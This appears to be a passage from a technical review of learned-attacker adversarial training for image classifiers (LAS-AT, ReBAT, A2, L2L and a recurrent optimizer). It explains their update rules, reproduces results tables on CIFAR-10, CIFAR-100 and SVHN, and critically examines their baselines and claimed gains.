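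A comparison with random search addresses the question more directly. Jia and colleagues compared LAS-AT with random search over the same range of settings, and with OHL and AdvHP, two methods that other researchers designed to learn data-augmentation settings. LAS-AT had the highest accuracy under every attack they tried. They plotted the results without stating the margins, and they did not explain how the random search worked. The comparison comes close to testing whether varied settings are enough if the search drew new settings for every image, but not if it tried a few fixed settings and kept the best. The supplement also places the learning-rate cuts for OHL and AdvHP at epochs 105 and 110 of 110, against 100 and 105 for LAS-PGD-AT. This may be a misprint, but if it is accurate, the competing methods spent half as long at a reduced learning rate.

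*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, which proposes ReBAT (rebalanced adversarial training), provides independent evidence on larger budgets. It argues that robust overfitting sets in when a cut in the learning rate lets the classifier memorize its training examples faster than the attack can challenge it. ReBAT makes that cut gentler, keeps a running average of the classifier's past weights, and penalizes the classifier when its predictions differ from those of the averaged model. A stronger attack after the cut should help for the same reason, so the paper also tests larger training budgets with weight averaging alone. All the scores below are for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a test budget of 8/255, and the first row comes from a separate set of runs in the same paper.

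| Training budget after the cut | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint (%) | AutoAttack, best checkpoint (%) | AutoAttack, last epoch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 83.50 | 49.89 | 43.83 |
| 10/255 | 80.66 | 50.89 | 46.13 |
| 12/255 | 78.17 | 50.99 | 47.66 |
| 14/255 | 73.92 | 50.28 | 48.53 |
| 16/255 | 69.51 | 49.58 | 48.53 |

Without a learned attacker, a budget of 10 or 12 raises the best AutoAttack accuracy by about a point, which is similar to many of LAS-AT's gains. The effect at the last epoch is several times larger and resembles the late robustness of LAS-Madry-AT. Larger budgets late in training could therefore explain a good part of LAS-AT's robust accuracy. The benefit shrinks when another technique has already dealt with robust overfitting. Adding a stronger attack to the full ReBAT method on a WRN-34-10 raised the best AutoAttack accuracy only from 54.78% to 54.80% and lowered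 clean accuracy from 85.25% to 81.65%.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, repeated the test on a PreActResNet-18, averaging three runs. When they raised ReBAT's training budget to 10/255 after the first cut in the learning rate, AutoAttack accuracy at the last epoch rose from 50.70% to 51.09%, but clean accuracy fell from 82.05% to 78.82%. The same change to their own method, which adds a further penalty to ReBAT, raised AutoAttack accuracy from 50.71% to 51.09% and lowered clean accuracy from 82.76% to 79.47%. They judged that the drop in clean accuracy outweighed the gain in AutoAttack accuracy and advised against the larger budget.

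The larger budgets lowered clean accuracy in all these experiments, whereas LAS-AT usually raises it. LAS-PGD-AT may do so because its budgets go as low as 3, and training on weak attacks lowers clean accuracy less. LAS-AWP's budgets range from 7 to 15 in the commands that Jia and colleagues published, and only one of those nine values is below the standard 8. The network can't weaken the attack through the other settings either, because even the mildest combination, 8 steps of size 2, can move a pixel value by 16 levels. If the published results came from these commands, LAS-AWP trained on attacks that were mostly stronger than AWP's. Yet its clean accuracy rose by 2.17 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.51 on CIFAR-100, the largest increases on those datasets.

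That result may come from fitting the attack to each image or from some other difference between the LAS-AWP and AWP runs, but a wider range of budgets does not explain it. A direct test would freeze the strategy network at its starting point, so that it draws settings from the same range almost at random, and train the classifier as before. A second run could raise the average budget on a fixed schedule that copies the drift Jia and colleagues observed. If both runs fell short of LAS-AWP on clean and AutoAttack accuracy, the remaining gap would measure the contribution of the learned choice.

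## A2: an attacker that chooses the operation at each step

PGD repeats one operation, a step of fixed size along the sign of the gradient. In A2, short for "automated attacker", a trainable model picks an operation and a step size at every step, separately for each image. Xu and colleagues trained this attacker only to raise the classifier's loss, whereas LAS-AT also rewards attacks that improve the classifier when it trains on them. A2 is therefore a direct attempt to solve PGD-AT's inner maximization more accurately. It keeps the budget at 8/255, so larger budgets cannot explain its results.

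### Ten cells with seven operations each

An A2 attack is a row of K cells, one for each attack step. Training uses ten. Each cell takes the image from the previous cell, computes the gradient g of the loss at that point, and moves the image:

$$x^{(k)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(k-1)}+s^{(k)}\,o^{(k)}(g)\Big)$$

Here o is the operation, s is the step size, and Π is the projection back into the budget. The attacker can choose from seven operations:

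| Operation | Direction of the step |
|---|---|
| FGSM | Sign of the gradient |
| FGM | The gradient itself |
| FGSMM | Sign of the gradient, with momentum from earlier steps |
| FGMM | The gradient itself, with momentum |
| Gaussian | Normally distributed noise |
| Uniform | Uniformly distributed noise |
| Identity | No change |

The step size is a weighted mix of η, η/10, η/100, η/1,000 and η/10,000. Xu and colleagues set η by hand, mostly to 2/255 or 8/255.

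The operations' outputs differ greatly in size. FGSM moves every pixel value by one unit, while a raw gradient entry is typically around 0.001, so one step size would not suit both. A2 therefore rescales each output to the same Euclidean length as FGSM's. For two pixel values with gradients of 0.003 and 0.001, FGSM gives 1 and 1, while FGM gives about 1.34 and 0.45 after rescaling, so the more sensitive pixel value moves three times as far.

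A2 can reproduce some familiar attacks. Choosing FGSM in all ten cells, with all the weight on a step size of 2/255, gives 10-step PGD from the clean image. Choosing Gaussian noise in the first cell, FGSM in the second and Identity in the other eight gives one-step FGSM with a random start. Ten cells allow 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, sequences of operations even before the step sizes vary, which is too many to try one by one.

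### How the attacker scores and draws an operation

The attacker uses attention, a technique that compares a query vector with a set of key vectors. The query comes from the current input gradient, which the attacker multiplies by a trainable matrix W_q. Each operation o has its own trainable key w_o, and its score is the dot product of the two:

$$e_o=(g\,W_q)\cdot w_o$$

Each cell has its own matrix and keys. The scores can differ between images and change during training because the gradient depends on the image, its label and the classifier's current weights. The five step sizes get their scores the same way.

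A softmax turns the seven scores into probabilities, and the program draws one operation. As in LAS-AT, a plain random draw would block ordinary gradient descent. LAS-AT gets around this with REINFORCE, and A2 with the Gumbel-softmax, which moves the randomness into a separate noise term κ:

$$\gamma=\mathrm{softmax}\big((e+\kappa)/\tau\big)$$

The program draws a noise value κ for each operation from the Gumbel distribution, which does not depend on the attacker's weights. The operation with the highest sum of score and noise is chosen, so each operation is selected with exactly its softmax probability. At a low temperature τ, the weights γ are close to 1 for the chosen operation and close to 0 for the rest. They are still a smooth function of the scores, so gradient descent can train the attacker. Xu and colleagues found that one noise sample per image was enough, since two or five gave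 similar results.

The following scores and noise values are hypothetical.

| Operation | Score | Probability | Noise | Score plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.0 | 0.397 | −0.3 | 1.7 |
| FGSMM | 1.5 | 0.241 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| FGM | 1.0 | 0.146 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| FGMM | 0.5 | 0.089 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Gaussian | 0.0 | 0.054 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Uniform | 0.0 | 0.054 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Identity | −1.0 | 0.020 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

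FGSM has the best score, but FGSMM gets the largest weight in this draw. With τ = 0.1, FGSMM's weight is 0.99995, practically a single choice. The derivative of that weight with respect to FGSMM's score is γ(1 − γ)/τ, or about 0.0005, so the attacker would learn very little from this draw. With τ = 1, the weight is only 0.51, but the derivative is about 0.25. A lower temperature brings the weights closer to a single choice, but in a draw like this one it also weakens the training signal.

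For the step size, A2 mixes the five values instead of drawing one. Suppose their scores are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0, from the largest step to the smallest. The softmax for step sizes has a temperature of 0.1, which gives weights of 0.624, 0.230, 0.084, 0.031 and 0.031. The mixed step is

$$(0.624+0.0230+0.0008+\dots)\,\eta\;\approx\;0.648\,\eta$$

With η = 2/255, the step is about 1.3 levels. If the momentum term is positive for a pixel value whose perturbation is 4 levels, the cell raises the perturbation to 5.3. Nearly all of the step comes from the largest of the five values, so the mix in effect sets a single step size between almost zero and η. At this η, A2 can make its steps shorter than PGD's usual 2 levels but not longer.

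### The training loop

For each batch, training with A2 runs in this order:

1. The program starts from the clean images. A random start occurs only if the first cell draws noise.
2. In each of the ten cells, it computes the input gradient, scores the options, draws an operation, mixes a step size, and moves the images within the budget.
3. It updates the classifier with one gradient step on the final perturbed images.
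4. It updates the attacker with one gradient step that raises the classifier's loss.

The objective requires the best possible attacker against every version of the classifier. Updating the attacker once per batch only approximates this, and the attacker is always slightly behind the classifier.

A2 takes slightly more computation than PGD. The attacker has 7.9 million weights, 17% as many as the classifier, but the classifier's forward and backward passes take most of the time. On a 34-layer wide residual network, Xu and colleagues measured 147.1 seconds for 10-step PGD and 157.6 seconds for 10-step A2, an increase of 7%. A training epoch with AWP took 970 seconds with A2 and 920 seconds without it.

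### Attack strength on fixed models

Before training any classifier, Xu and colleagues tested the attacker alone on four publicly released robust models. They froze each model, trained an attacker against it, and compared that attacker with PGD from a random start. The table gives the models' robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. RST-AWP was also trained on extra unlabelled images.

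| Model | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | A2-10, η = 2/255 | A2-10, η = 8/255 | A2-20, η = 2/255 | A2-20, η = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 54.78 | 53.76 | 53.28 | 54.09 | 53.65 | 53.52 | 53.24 |
| TRADES-AWP | 60.22 | 59.64 | 59.49 | 59.67 | 59.60 | 59.38 | 59.34 |
| MART-AWP | 60.38 | 59.52 | 59.29 | 59.76 | 59.51 | 59.42 | 59.25 |
| RST-AWP | 64.68 | 64.14 | 64.03 | 64.27 | 64.17 | 64.02 | 63.97 |

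A2 beats PGD in every case when both use the same number of steps, but the differences are small. On TRADES-AWP, ten steps of A2 lower accuracy by 0.55 points more than ten steps of PGD. Twenty steps of A2 beat 100 steps of PGD by 0.11 points, or 11 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. With the larger η, 20 steps of A2 beat 100 steps of PGD on all four models, by 4 to 15 images.

Xu and colleagues describe this as a better attack that takes one-fifth of the computation. That figure includes the attack steps but not the training of the attacker, which needed 10 to 20 epochs to become stable. In the first epochs, the attacker combined operations almost at random, and its attacks were much weaker than later ones. Learning therefore makes the attack stronger, although PGD was already close to the strength that A2 eventually reached.

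The sensitivity tests also measured attack strength, not the accuracy of classifiers trained with A2. With different learning rates and values of η, 10-step A2 reduced TRADES-AWP's accuracy to between 59.49% and 59.93%. All of these results are below the 60.22% for PGD-10, but some are above and some below the 59.64% for PGD-20. One setting, η = 8/255 with a learning rate of 0.001, appears in both sets of results, with 59.60% in one and 59.53% in the other. This 0.07-point difference is larger than three of the four margins by which 20-step A2, with the same η, beats PGD-100.

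Changing the loss that the attack maximizes lowers accuracy much more than choosing the operations does. When Xu and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the C&W loss, accuracy on TRADES-AWP fell from 59.64% to 57.07%. Adding A2 to the C&W attack lowered it only slightly further, to 56.98%. On the other three models, changing the loss lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 3.8 points, and adding A2 lowered it by another 0.15 to 0.63 points. The attacker space does not include the choice of loss, which Xu and colleagues left for future work.

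### Accuracy after training with A2

The main training results are for WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the accuracy reported for the base method, then the accuracy with A2.

| Base method | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | C&W (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 87.30 → 84.54 | 52.68 → 54.68 | 50.73 → 51.17 | 47.04 → 48.36 |
| TRADES | 84.65 → 85.54 | 56.33 → 59.84 | 54.20 → 56.61 | 53.08 → 55.03 |
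| MART | 84.17 → 84.53 | 57.88 → 59.57 | 54.58 → 54.66 | 51.10 → 52.38 |
| AWP | 85.57 → 87.54 | 58.14 → 59.50 | 55.96 → 57.42 | 54.04 → 54.86 |

AutoAttack accuracy rises in all four comparisons, by 0.82 to 1.95 points, so gradient masking probably does not explain the whole improvement. But for PGD-AT, TRADES and AWP, the gain under AutoAttack is only 56% to 66% of the gain under PGD-20. Some of what the classifier learns from A2 seems to help mainly against attacks that resemble PGD.

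Xu and colleagues also trained a smaller network, PreActResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They tested it with PGD-20:

| Dataset | Base method | Best checkpoint (%) | Last epoch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | PGD-AT | 53.36 → 56.76 | 44.49 → 44.75 |
| SVHN | AWP | 59.12 → 61.42 | 55.87 → 58.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | 52.79 → 52.96 | 44.44 → 44.59 |
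| CIFAR-10 | AWP | 55.39 → 55.71 | 54.73 → 55.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT | 27.22 → 28.14 | 20.82 → 20.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | AWP | 30.71 → 31.36 | 30.28 → 30.73 |

On CIFAR-10, A2 adds just 0.17 points to PGD-AT's best result and 0.32 to AWP's. It also does not prevent robust overfitting, since the PGD-AT version still loses more than eight points between the best checkpoint and the last. Xu and colleagues found slightly larger gains, between 0.65 and 1.04 points, when they tested a ResNet-18 against perturbations computed on three other networks, though these transferred attacks are much weaker than PGD-20.

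The large gain on SVHN may be due to the PGD baseline's small step size. The baseline takes ten steps of 1/255, too few to cross the budget from one boundary to the other. If A2 kept the η of 2/255 or 8/255 from the attack tests, it could cover the whole budget. In that case, a larger PGD step might have achieved the same improvement.

In the first cell, the attacker soon stopped using momentum, which is useless before there is an earlier gradient to build on, and chose mostly FGSM and FGM, with some noise. In the tenth cell, its choices varied early in training, but by the end it chose the two momentum operations most often. On SVHN, it dropped FGSMM, its most frequent choice on CIFAR-10, and used FGMM more.

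### Where the baseline figures come from

Most of the baseline results match figures in earlier papers to two decimals, so Xu and colleagues almost certainly copied them instead of running the baselines again. The TRADES, MART and AWP rows for WRN-34-10 match those of Wu and colleagues, as do the PGD-AT and AWP rows for the smaller network. The 57.88% listed for MART under PGD-20 is actually its accuracy under 100-step PGD. Its PGD-20 accuracy is 58.56%, which reduces A2's gain there from 1.69 points to 1.01.

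The PGD-AT row for the large network has a different origin. Its clean, PGD-20 and C&W figures match a row in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced MART. The runs in that paper first cut the learning rate at epoch 75, whereas the A2 version trained for 120 epochs and first cut it at epoch 60. The two models therefore differ in training schedule as well as attack.

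This baseline is also weak. On the same architecture, Wu and colleagues' plain PGD-AT model beats PGD-AT with A2 on every measure in the table, with 52.60% against 48.36% under AutoAttack. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) reports an even lower baseline, 46.26% under AutoAttack, for its own run of PGD-AT on WRN-34-10. Published results for nominally the same method thus differ by more than six points, over three times A2's largest AutoAttack gain.

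The AWP comparison is the fairest of the four. Xu and colleagues trained AWP with A2 for 200 epochs, using the same learning rates and weight decay as Wu and colleagues. The published code, *A2 efficient automated attacker for boosting adversarial training*, extends the AWP code, so the two runs probably share most other details too. A2 adds 0.82 points under AutoAttack in this comparison. Wu and colleagues reported a standard deviation below 0.40 points over five runs, so chance alone probably does not explain this gain, though it could easily explain the gains of 0.17 and 0.32 points on the smaller network.

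### Can a slightly stronger attack explain the gains?

On the four fixed models, 10-step A2 with η = 2/255 was stronger than PGD-10 but slightly weaker than PGD-20. If attack strength is what matters, training with A2 should help about as much as training with somewhat fewer than 20 PGD steps. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, measured the benefit of extra steps on CIFAR-10:

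| PGD steps in training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86.32 | 50.05 |
| 10 | 84.85 ± 1.20 | 50.80 ± 0.23 |
| 16 | 85.90 | 51.31 |

Going from 10 steps to 16 added 0.51 points of robust accuracy, with diminishing returns. *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020) shows a similar relation on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Adaptive step sizes made PGD about 1.2 points stronger, and training with them raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points. Both results suggest that making the training attack half a point stronger makes the classifier roughly half a point more robust.

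This would account for more than half of the AutoAttack gain over AWP, but only about a quarter of the 1.95 points over TRADES. The TRADES run may also differ in the loss its attack maximizes. TRADES normally perturbs images to increase the KL term, whose gradient is zero at the clean image, where A2 begins. The A2 algorithm as printed takes the gradient of a loss on the true label, and Xu and colleagues describe TRADES as replacing the classifier's loss. If their code follows this description, TRADES with A2 trains on cross-entropy attacks, and its gain reflects changes to both the attacker and the loss it maximizes.

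The changes in clean accuracy are harder to explain by a stronger attack. Clean accuracy fell by 2.76 points for PGD-AT, which Xu and colleagues attributed to the stronger perturbations. They attributed the rises for the other methods to regularization, which also shapes the attacker's training. That is plausible for TRADES and MART, whose losses reward similar predictions on clean and perturbed images. AWP's loss has no such term, yet its clean accuracy rose by 1.97 points, the largest increase among the four methods. This may be because A2's attacks were milder than PGD's during part of training, while the attacker was still learning or when it drew the Identity operation.

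Xu and colleagues did not train a classifier with longer PGD, PGD plus momentum, or an untrained attacker. By their timings, 11-step PGD would take about 161 seconds and 10-step A2 takes 158, so a baseline with one extra PGD step would have taken nearly the same time as A2.

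## L2L and the recurrent optimizer: networks that compute the perturbation from gradients

A2 picks each attack step from a set of hand-written operations. Two earlier methods instead used a neural network to compute the perturbation from the gradient. The older one, L2L ("learning to learn"), dates from 2018. In *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (2019), Jiang, Chen and colleagues trained a convolutional network to turn an image and its gradient into a complete perturbation in one or two steps. In *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020), Yuanhao Xiong and Cho-Jui Hsieh used a tiny recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next, to compute ten successive steps. As in A2, both attackers are trained only to raise the classifier's loss.

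### The update rules beside PGD's

Let g(x′) be the gradient of the classifier's loss at an image x′. The rules are then:

$$\text{PGD:}\quad \delta^{(t+1)}=\mathrm{clip}\big(\delta^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,g(x+\delta^{(t)})\big)$$

$$\text{L2L, one step:}\quad \delta^{(1)}=G_\phi\big(x,\,g(x)\big),\qquad G_\phi=\epsilon\tanh(c_\phi)$$

$$\text{L2L, two steps:}\quad \delta^{(2)}=\mathrm{clip}\big(\delta^{(1)}+G_\phi(x+\delta^{(1)},\,g(x+\delta^{(1)}))\big)$$

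$$\text{Recurrent:}\quad \delta^{(t+1)}=\mathrm{clip}\big(\delta^{(t)}+\tanh(Vh^{(t)})\big),\qquad h^{(t+1)}=\tanh\big(U\,g(x+\delta^{(t)})+Wh^{(t)}\big)$$

In L2L, φ stands for the attacker's weights and c_φ for the output of its last convolution. In the recurrent rule, h is the memory and U, V and W are the weights. PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient, while both learned rules use its size too. L2L also uses the image.

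The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so multiplying its output by ε keeps L2L's first step within the budget. With a budget of 8 levels, a raw output of 0.5 for some pixel value becomes a change of 3.7 levels, and a raw output of 3 becomes almost 8. The second step uses the same weights and can add up to another 8 levels, so the total needs clipping. If the second step adds 6 levels to the 3.7, clipping reduces the total from 9.7 to 8.

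The recurrent rule does not multiply its tanh output by ε. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a single step could in principle change a value by the whole range, so the network has to learn small steps or rely on the clip to limit them.

### Training L2L's attacker and classifier together

L2L's attacker has a convolutional layer, three residual blocks and a final convolutional layer, and it processes the image at full resolution. For each batch, training runs as follows:

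1. The program passes the clean images through the classifier and computes the gradient for every pixel value.
2. The attacker takes each image and its gradient and outputs a perturbation.
3. One gradient step on the classifier's weights lowers the loss on the perturbed images.
4. One gradient step on the attacker's weights raises that loss.

PGD optimizes each image's perturbation from scratch, whereas L2L trains one attacker for all images, so the attacker can learn structure that many perturbations share. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, the two-step attacker's perturbation of a cat image is much smoother than those from FGSM and PGD.

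Like a generative adversarial network (GAN), L2L trains two networks against each other. In a GAN, a generator turns random noise into fake images while a second network learns to tell them from real ones. L2L's attacker instead alters real images and receives the classifier's gradient. Jiang and colleagues also tried a "naive attacker" that receives only the image. This version is closer to a GAN.

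Training two networks against each other can fail to converge. Suppose the classifier controls one number x, the attacker controls one number y, and the loss is xy. The balance point is x = y = 0. If the pair starts at (1, 0) and both sides take gradient steps of 0.1, it moves to (1, 0.1), then to (0.99, 0.2), and keeps circling the balance point, with its distance from that point growing by about 37% per lap. Jiang and colleagues gave this example with a step of 0.0001, which makes the path almost a perfect circle.

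They offered it as a warning about any adversarial training that solves the inner maximization inexactly, and it applies even more directly to L2L. If y had to stay between −1 and 1 and the attacker found the best y every time, the loss would be |x|, and the classifier would soon bring x close to 0. PGD approximates this by running a new search against the current classifier, whereas L2L makes one small update to its attacker per batch.

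Two design choices are meant to counter the instability. The attacker receives the gradient, which contains information about how the current classifier responds. The two networks also learn at different speeds, a technique Jiang and colleagues took from GAN training. The classifier's learning rate starts at 0.1 and is divided by 10 at epochs 30, 60 and 90 of 100. The attacker uses Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, with a constant learning rate of 0.001.

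### L2L's accuracy and training time

Jiang and colleagues trained WRN-34-10 classifiers and tested them with a budget of 0.031, almost exactly 8/255. They repeated each test five times with different random seeds and reported the worst result.

| Dataset | Training method | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | PGD-100 (%) | C&W (%) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | 87.30 | 47.04 | not given | not given | 1,311 |
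| CIFAR-10 | L2L, image only | 94.53 | 0.01 | not given | not given | 294 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2L, one step | 85.84 | 51.17 | 47.72 | 53.50 | 618 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2L, two steps | 85.35 | 54.32 | 52.12 | 57.07 | 805 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT | 62.68 | 23.75 | 22.06 | 25.95 | 1,355 |
| CIFAR-100 | L2L, one step | 62.18 | 28.67 | 26.69 | 29.65 | 623 |
| CIFAR-100 | L2L, two steps | 60.95 | 31.03 | 29.75 | 32.28 | 825 |

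On CIFAR-10, one-step L2L takes 47% as long as PGD-AT, and two-step L2L takes 61%. One-step L2L computes only one extra input gradient, but it still takes almost six times as long as standard training, which needs 107 seconds per epoch, because the attacker itself is slow to run. A "slim" attacker that shrinks the image internally cut the time from about 620 seconds to 480.

L2L's gain in robustness on CIFAR-10 depends on an old baseline. Jiang and colleagues took the PGD-AT accuracy from Mądry and colleagues rather than training their own PGD-AT classifier for this dataset. They list it as 47.04% under PGD-20, but Mądry and colleagues' table gives 45.8%. Wu and colleagues' plain PGD-AT, on the same architecture, beat two-step L2L on both robust and clean accuracy, reaching 56.10% under PGD-20 and 86.07% on clean images.

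On CIFAR-100, Jiang and colleagues did train the baseline, using the same learning-rate schedule as for L2L, and two-step L2L beats it by 7.3 points under PGD-20 and 7.7 under PGD-100. But this baseline is weak too. It reaches only 23.75% robust accuracy under PGD-20, while the early-stopped PGD-AT in the LAS-AT paper reaches 27.86% on the same dataset and architecture even under AutoAttack. Jiang and colleagues do not describe any early stopping, and their schedule continues for 70 epochs after the first cut in the learning rate, so robust overfitting may have lowered the baseline's accuracy by several points. L2L may have overfit less, which would be an advantage, but early stopping provides much of the same benefit without a learned attacker.

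The C&W column is also suspicious. Croce and Hein ran PGD with different losses on 43 published models. For the version of PGD that was most often the strongest, average accuracy was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the C&W loss. But in Jiang's table, every C&W score is higher than the PGD-20 score beside it, including the score for PGD-AT. The C&W attack was therefore probably weak, and these scores add little to the evidence from PGD.

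### The recurrent optimizer: 120 weights for every pixel value

Xiong and Hsieh observed that PGD-AT improves when a line search picks each step size, but the search takes too much computation, so they wanted a network to learn good steps instead. Their attacker works on one pixel value at a time. It takes that value's gradient, updates a memory of ten numbers, and outputs a step. The network has 120 weights, with ten each in U and V and 100 in W.

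All 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image share these weights, but each has its own memory, so two values with different gradient histories can get different steps. The attacker does not receive neighbouring pixels as input, so its only information about the rest of the image comes through the gradient.

The rule can imitate familiar attacks, which is easiest to see with a memory of one number. If W is zero and U is very large, h is close to +1 or −1 depending on the gradient's sign, and every step has the size tanh(V). This is PGD. For a typical gradient entry of 0.001, U would have to be about 3,000. If all the values are small instead, tanh(z) is close to z, and the step is approximately

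$$VU\big(g_{\text{latest}}+W\,g_{\text{previous}}+W^2\,g_{\text{one before}}+\dots\big)$$

This is a gradient step with momentum, where W sets how quickly the influence of older gradients decays. Training can find rules between these two, or others that have no name.

As printed, the equations compute each step from the memory before updating it with the newest gradient. The memory starts at zero, so the first of the ten steps would not change the image. This is probably a notation error, because in Xiong and Hsieh's plots the learned attack is furthest ahead of PGD in the first few steps.

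Recurrent networks usually add a constant, called a bias, inside each tanh. Xiong and Hsieh removed both biases because a constant would keep changing the image after the attack had reached a peak of the loss. A bias of 0.01 in the output would change every pixel value by about 2.5 levels per step, more than PGD's usual step of 2, even if the gradient and memory were both zero. Removing the biases also means that reversing the sign of every gradient reverses every step.

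To train the attacker, the program "unrolls" the attack. It runs all ten steps, records the loss after each one, and treats the steps as layers of a single deep network. The attacker's objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=\sum_{t=1}^{10} t\;L\big(f_\theta(x'_t),\,y\big)$$

φ is the attacker's 120 parameters, f_θ is the classifier and x′_t is the image after t steps. The last step has ten times the weight of the first but only 18% of the total, so an attacker that raises the loss early scores better than one that reaches the same loss only at the end. Training backpropagates the gradient of this sum through all ten steps. Such gradients can explode over long chains of steps, and shortening the chain can make a learned optimizer favour quick gains over better final results. Xiong and Hsieh reported no exploding gradients with ten steps.

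The classifier trains only on the final image. The attack starts from the clean image plus a little Gaussian noise, so that TRADES's KL term has a nonzero gradient.

### What the recurrent optimizer adds to PGD-AT and TRADES

Xiong and Hsieh compared each base method with a version in which the recurrent network replaces PGD. Every attack in training took ten steps. They trained each model five times and reported the lowest accuracy. They limited test perturbations to 0.3 of the pixel range on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10, they used VGG-16 (an older convolutional network) and a wide residual network.

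| Dataset and classifier | Base method | Clean (%) | PGD-100 (%) | C&W (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | PGD-AT | 99.17 → 99.20 | 94.28 → 95.62 | 98.38 → 98.75 |
| MNIST, small network | TRADES | 99.52 → 99.46 | 95.50 → 95.83 | 98.72 → 98.85 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | PGD-AT | 81.11 → 81.22 | 40.75 → 42.89 | 42.26 → 43.67 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | TRADES | 78.08 → 80.76 | 48.30 → 49.42 | 45.94 → 47.23 |
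| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | PGD-AT | 86.28 → 85.92 | 45.13 → 45.98 | 46.64 → 47.26 |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | TRADES | 85.89 → 84.21 | 52.68 → 55.68 | 53.68 → 54.11 |
| Restricted ImageNet, ResNet-18 | PGD-AT | 91.43 → 90.28 | 4.88 → 6.04 | 9.04 → 12.98 |
| Restricted ImageNet, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 72.51 → 73.84 | 4.80 → 5.79 | 10.47 → 13.22 |

Robust accuracy rises in every comparison, and here the baselines come from the same study. But the last two rows are weak evidence, because Xiong and Hsieh only fine-tuned a standard classifier for two epochs on Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, and they used a training budget one-fifth of the test budget.

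The largest gain on CIFAR-10, 3.00 points for TRADES on the wide network, is only 0.43 points under C&W. Clean accuracy also falls by 1.68 points, so the classifier may have moved along the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues' ordinary TRADES, also on a wide residual network, has 84.65% clean accuracy and 54.20% under C&W, almost the same as the version with the recurrent attacker. But on VGG-16, clean accuracy and both robust accuracies all rise, which a shift along the trade-off cannot explain.

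The learned attacker is stronger than PGD with the same number of steps. The VGG-16 classifier trained with plain PGD-AT had an accuracy of 42.32% under PGD-10, 41.07% under ten steps of the learned attacker, and 40.75% under PGD-100. Its accuracy was 40.70% under 40 learned steps, although the attacker was trained with only ten. The attacker was also trained against a different classifier, so its rule works on a network it was not trained against.

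This strength makes training on VGG-16 take 2.2 to 2.3 times as long. An epoch took 269 seconds instead of 122 with PGD-AT, and 444 instead of 189 with TRADES. In the same time, PGD-AT could run about 23 attack steps instead of 10. Gowal and colleagues found that going from 10 steps to 16 already added half a point of robust accuracy, not far below the 0.85 and 0.62 points that the recurrent optimizer added to PGD-AT on the wide network. Xiong and Hsieh did not run a baseline with equal training time.

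### Are convolutional attackers too large to train?

Xiong and Hsieh argued that a convolutional attacker is hard to train because it has too many weights, and that it cannot capture how an update rule should behave over many steps. Their evidence comes from L2LDA, a later convolutional attacker that also takes random noise as input. L2LDA has 500,944 weights, more than 4,000 times as many as the recurrent network, and an epoch on VGG-16 took 1,972 seconds. The resulting classifier's lowest accuracy across their attacks was 34.27%, compared with 40.75% for plain PGD-AT. On the wide network the gap was smaller, 44.19% against 45.13%.

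They did not test L2L, whose results fit the argument poorly. If each of its residual blocks contains the usual two 3-by-3 convolutions, L2L's attacker has about 1.6 million weights, three times as many as L2LDA's. Two-step L2L keeps 52.12% accuracy under PGD-100 on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.98% for PGD-AT with the recurrent attacker. The studies used different training schedules and attack step sizes, so the six-point gap does not fairly measure which attacker is better, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the larger attacker fails to train.

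L2L's own variants provide a better test. The image-only attacker has nearly the same network as the one-step attacker, since leaving out the gradient removes only three input channels and fewer than 2,000 weights. Yet robust accuracy drops from 51.17% to 0.01%, so whether this attacker works depends on the gradient input rather than the number of weights.

Jiang and colleagues suspected that a large number of weights makes the attacker easier to train, as some researchers believe of neural networks in general, but they did not test this by varying the size. The slim attacker trained unstably until they added a connection that carries its input directly to the last layer. They blamed the instability on detail lost in shrinking the image. Even with that connection, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 75.36% when the slim attacker used two steps, ten points below the one-step version. Convolutional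 attackers can thus be hard to train, as Xiong and Hsieh said, though L2L's failures have more to do with missing information than with size.

### Learning to resist only the learned attacker

A classifier trained with a learned attacker is trained only on the perturbations that attacker produces. Suppose the attacker changes only the red values of each image. The classifier can lower its training loss by relying on green and blue, so it looks robust in training even though an attack on green or blue would succeed. If the attacker later switches to green, the classifier can go back to relying on red, and the two may cycle like x and y in the earlier example. The attacker can also get stuck, because once the classifier labels all the perturbed images correctly and confidently, the loss is nearly flat and the attacker has little gradient to learn from.

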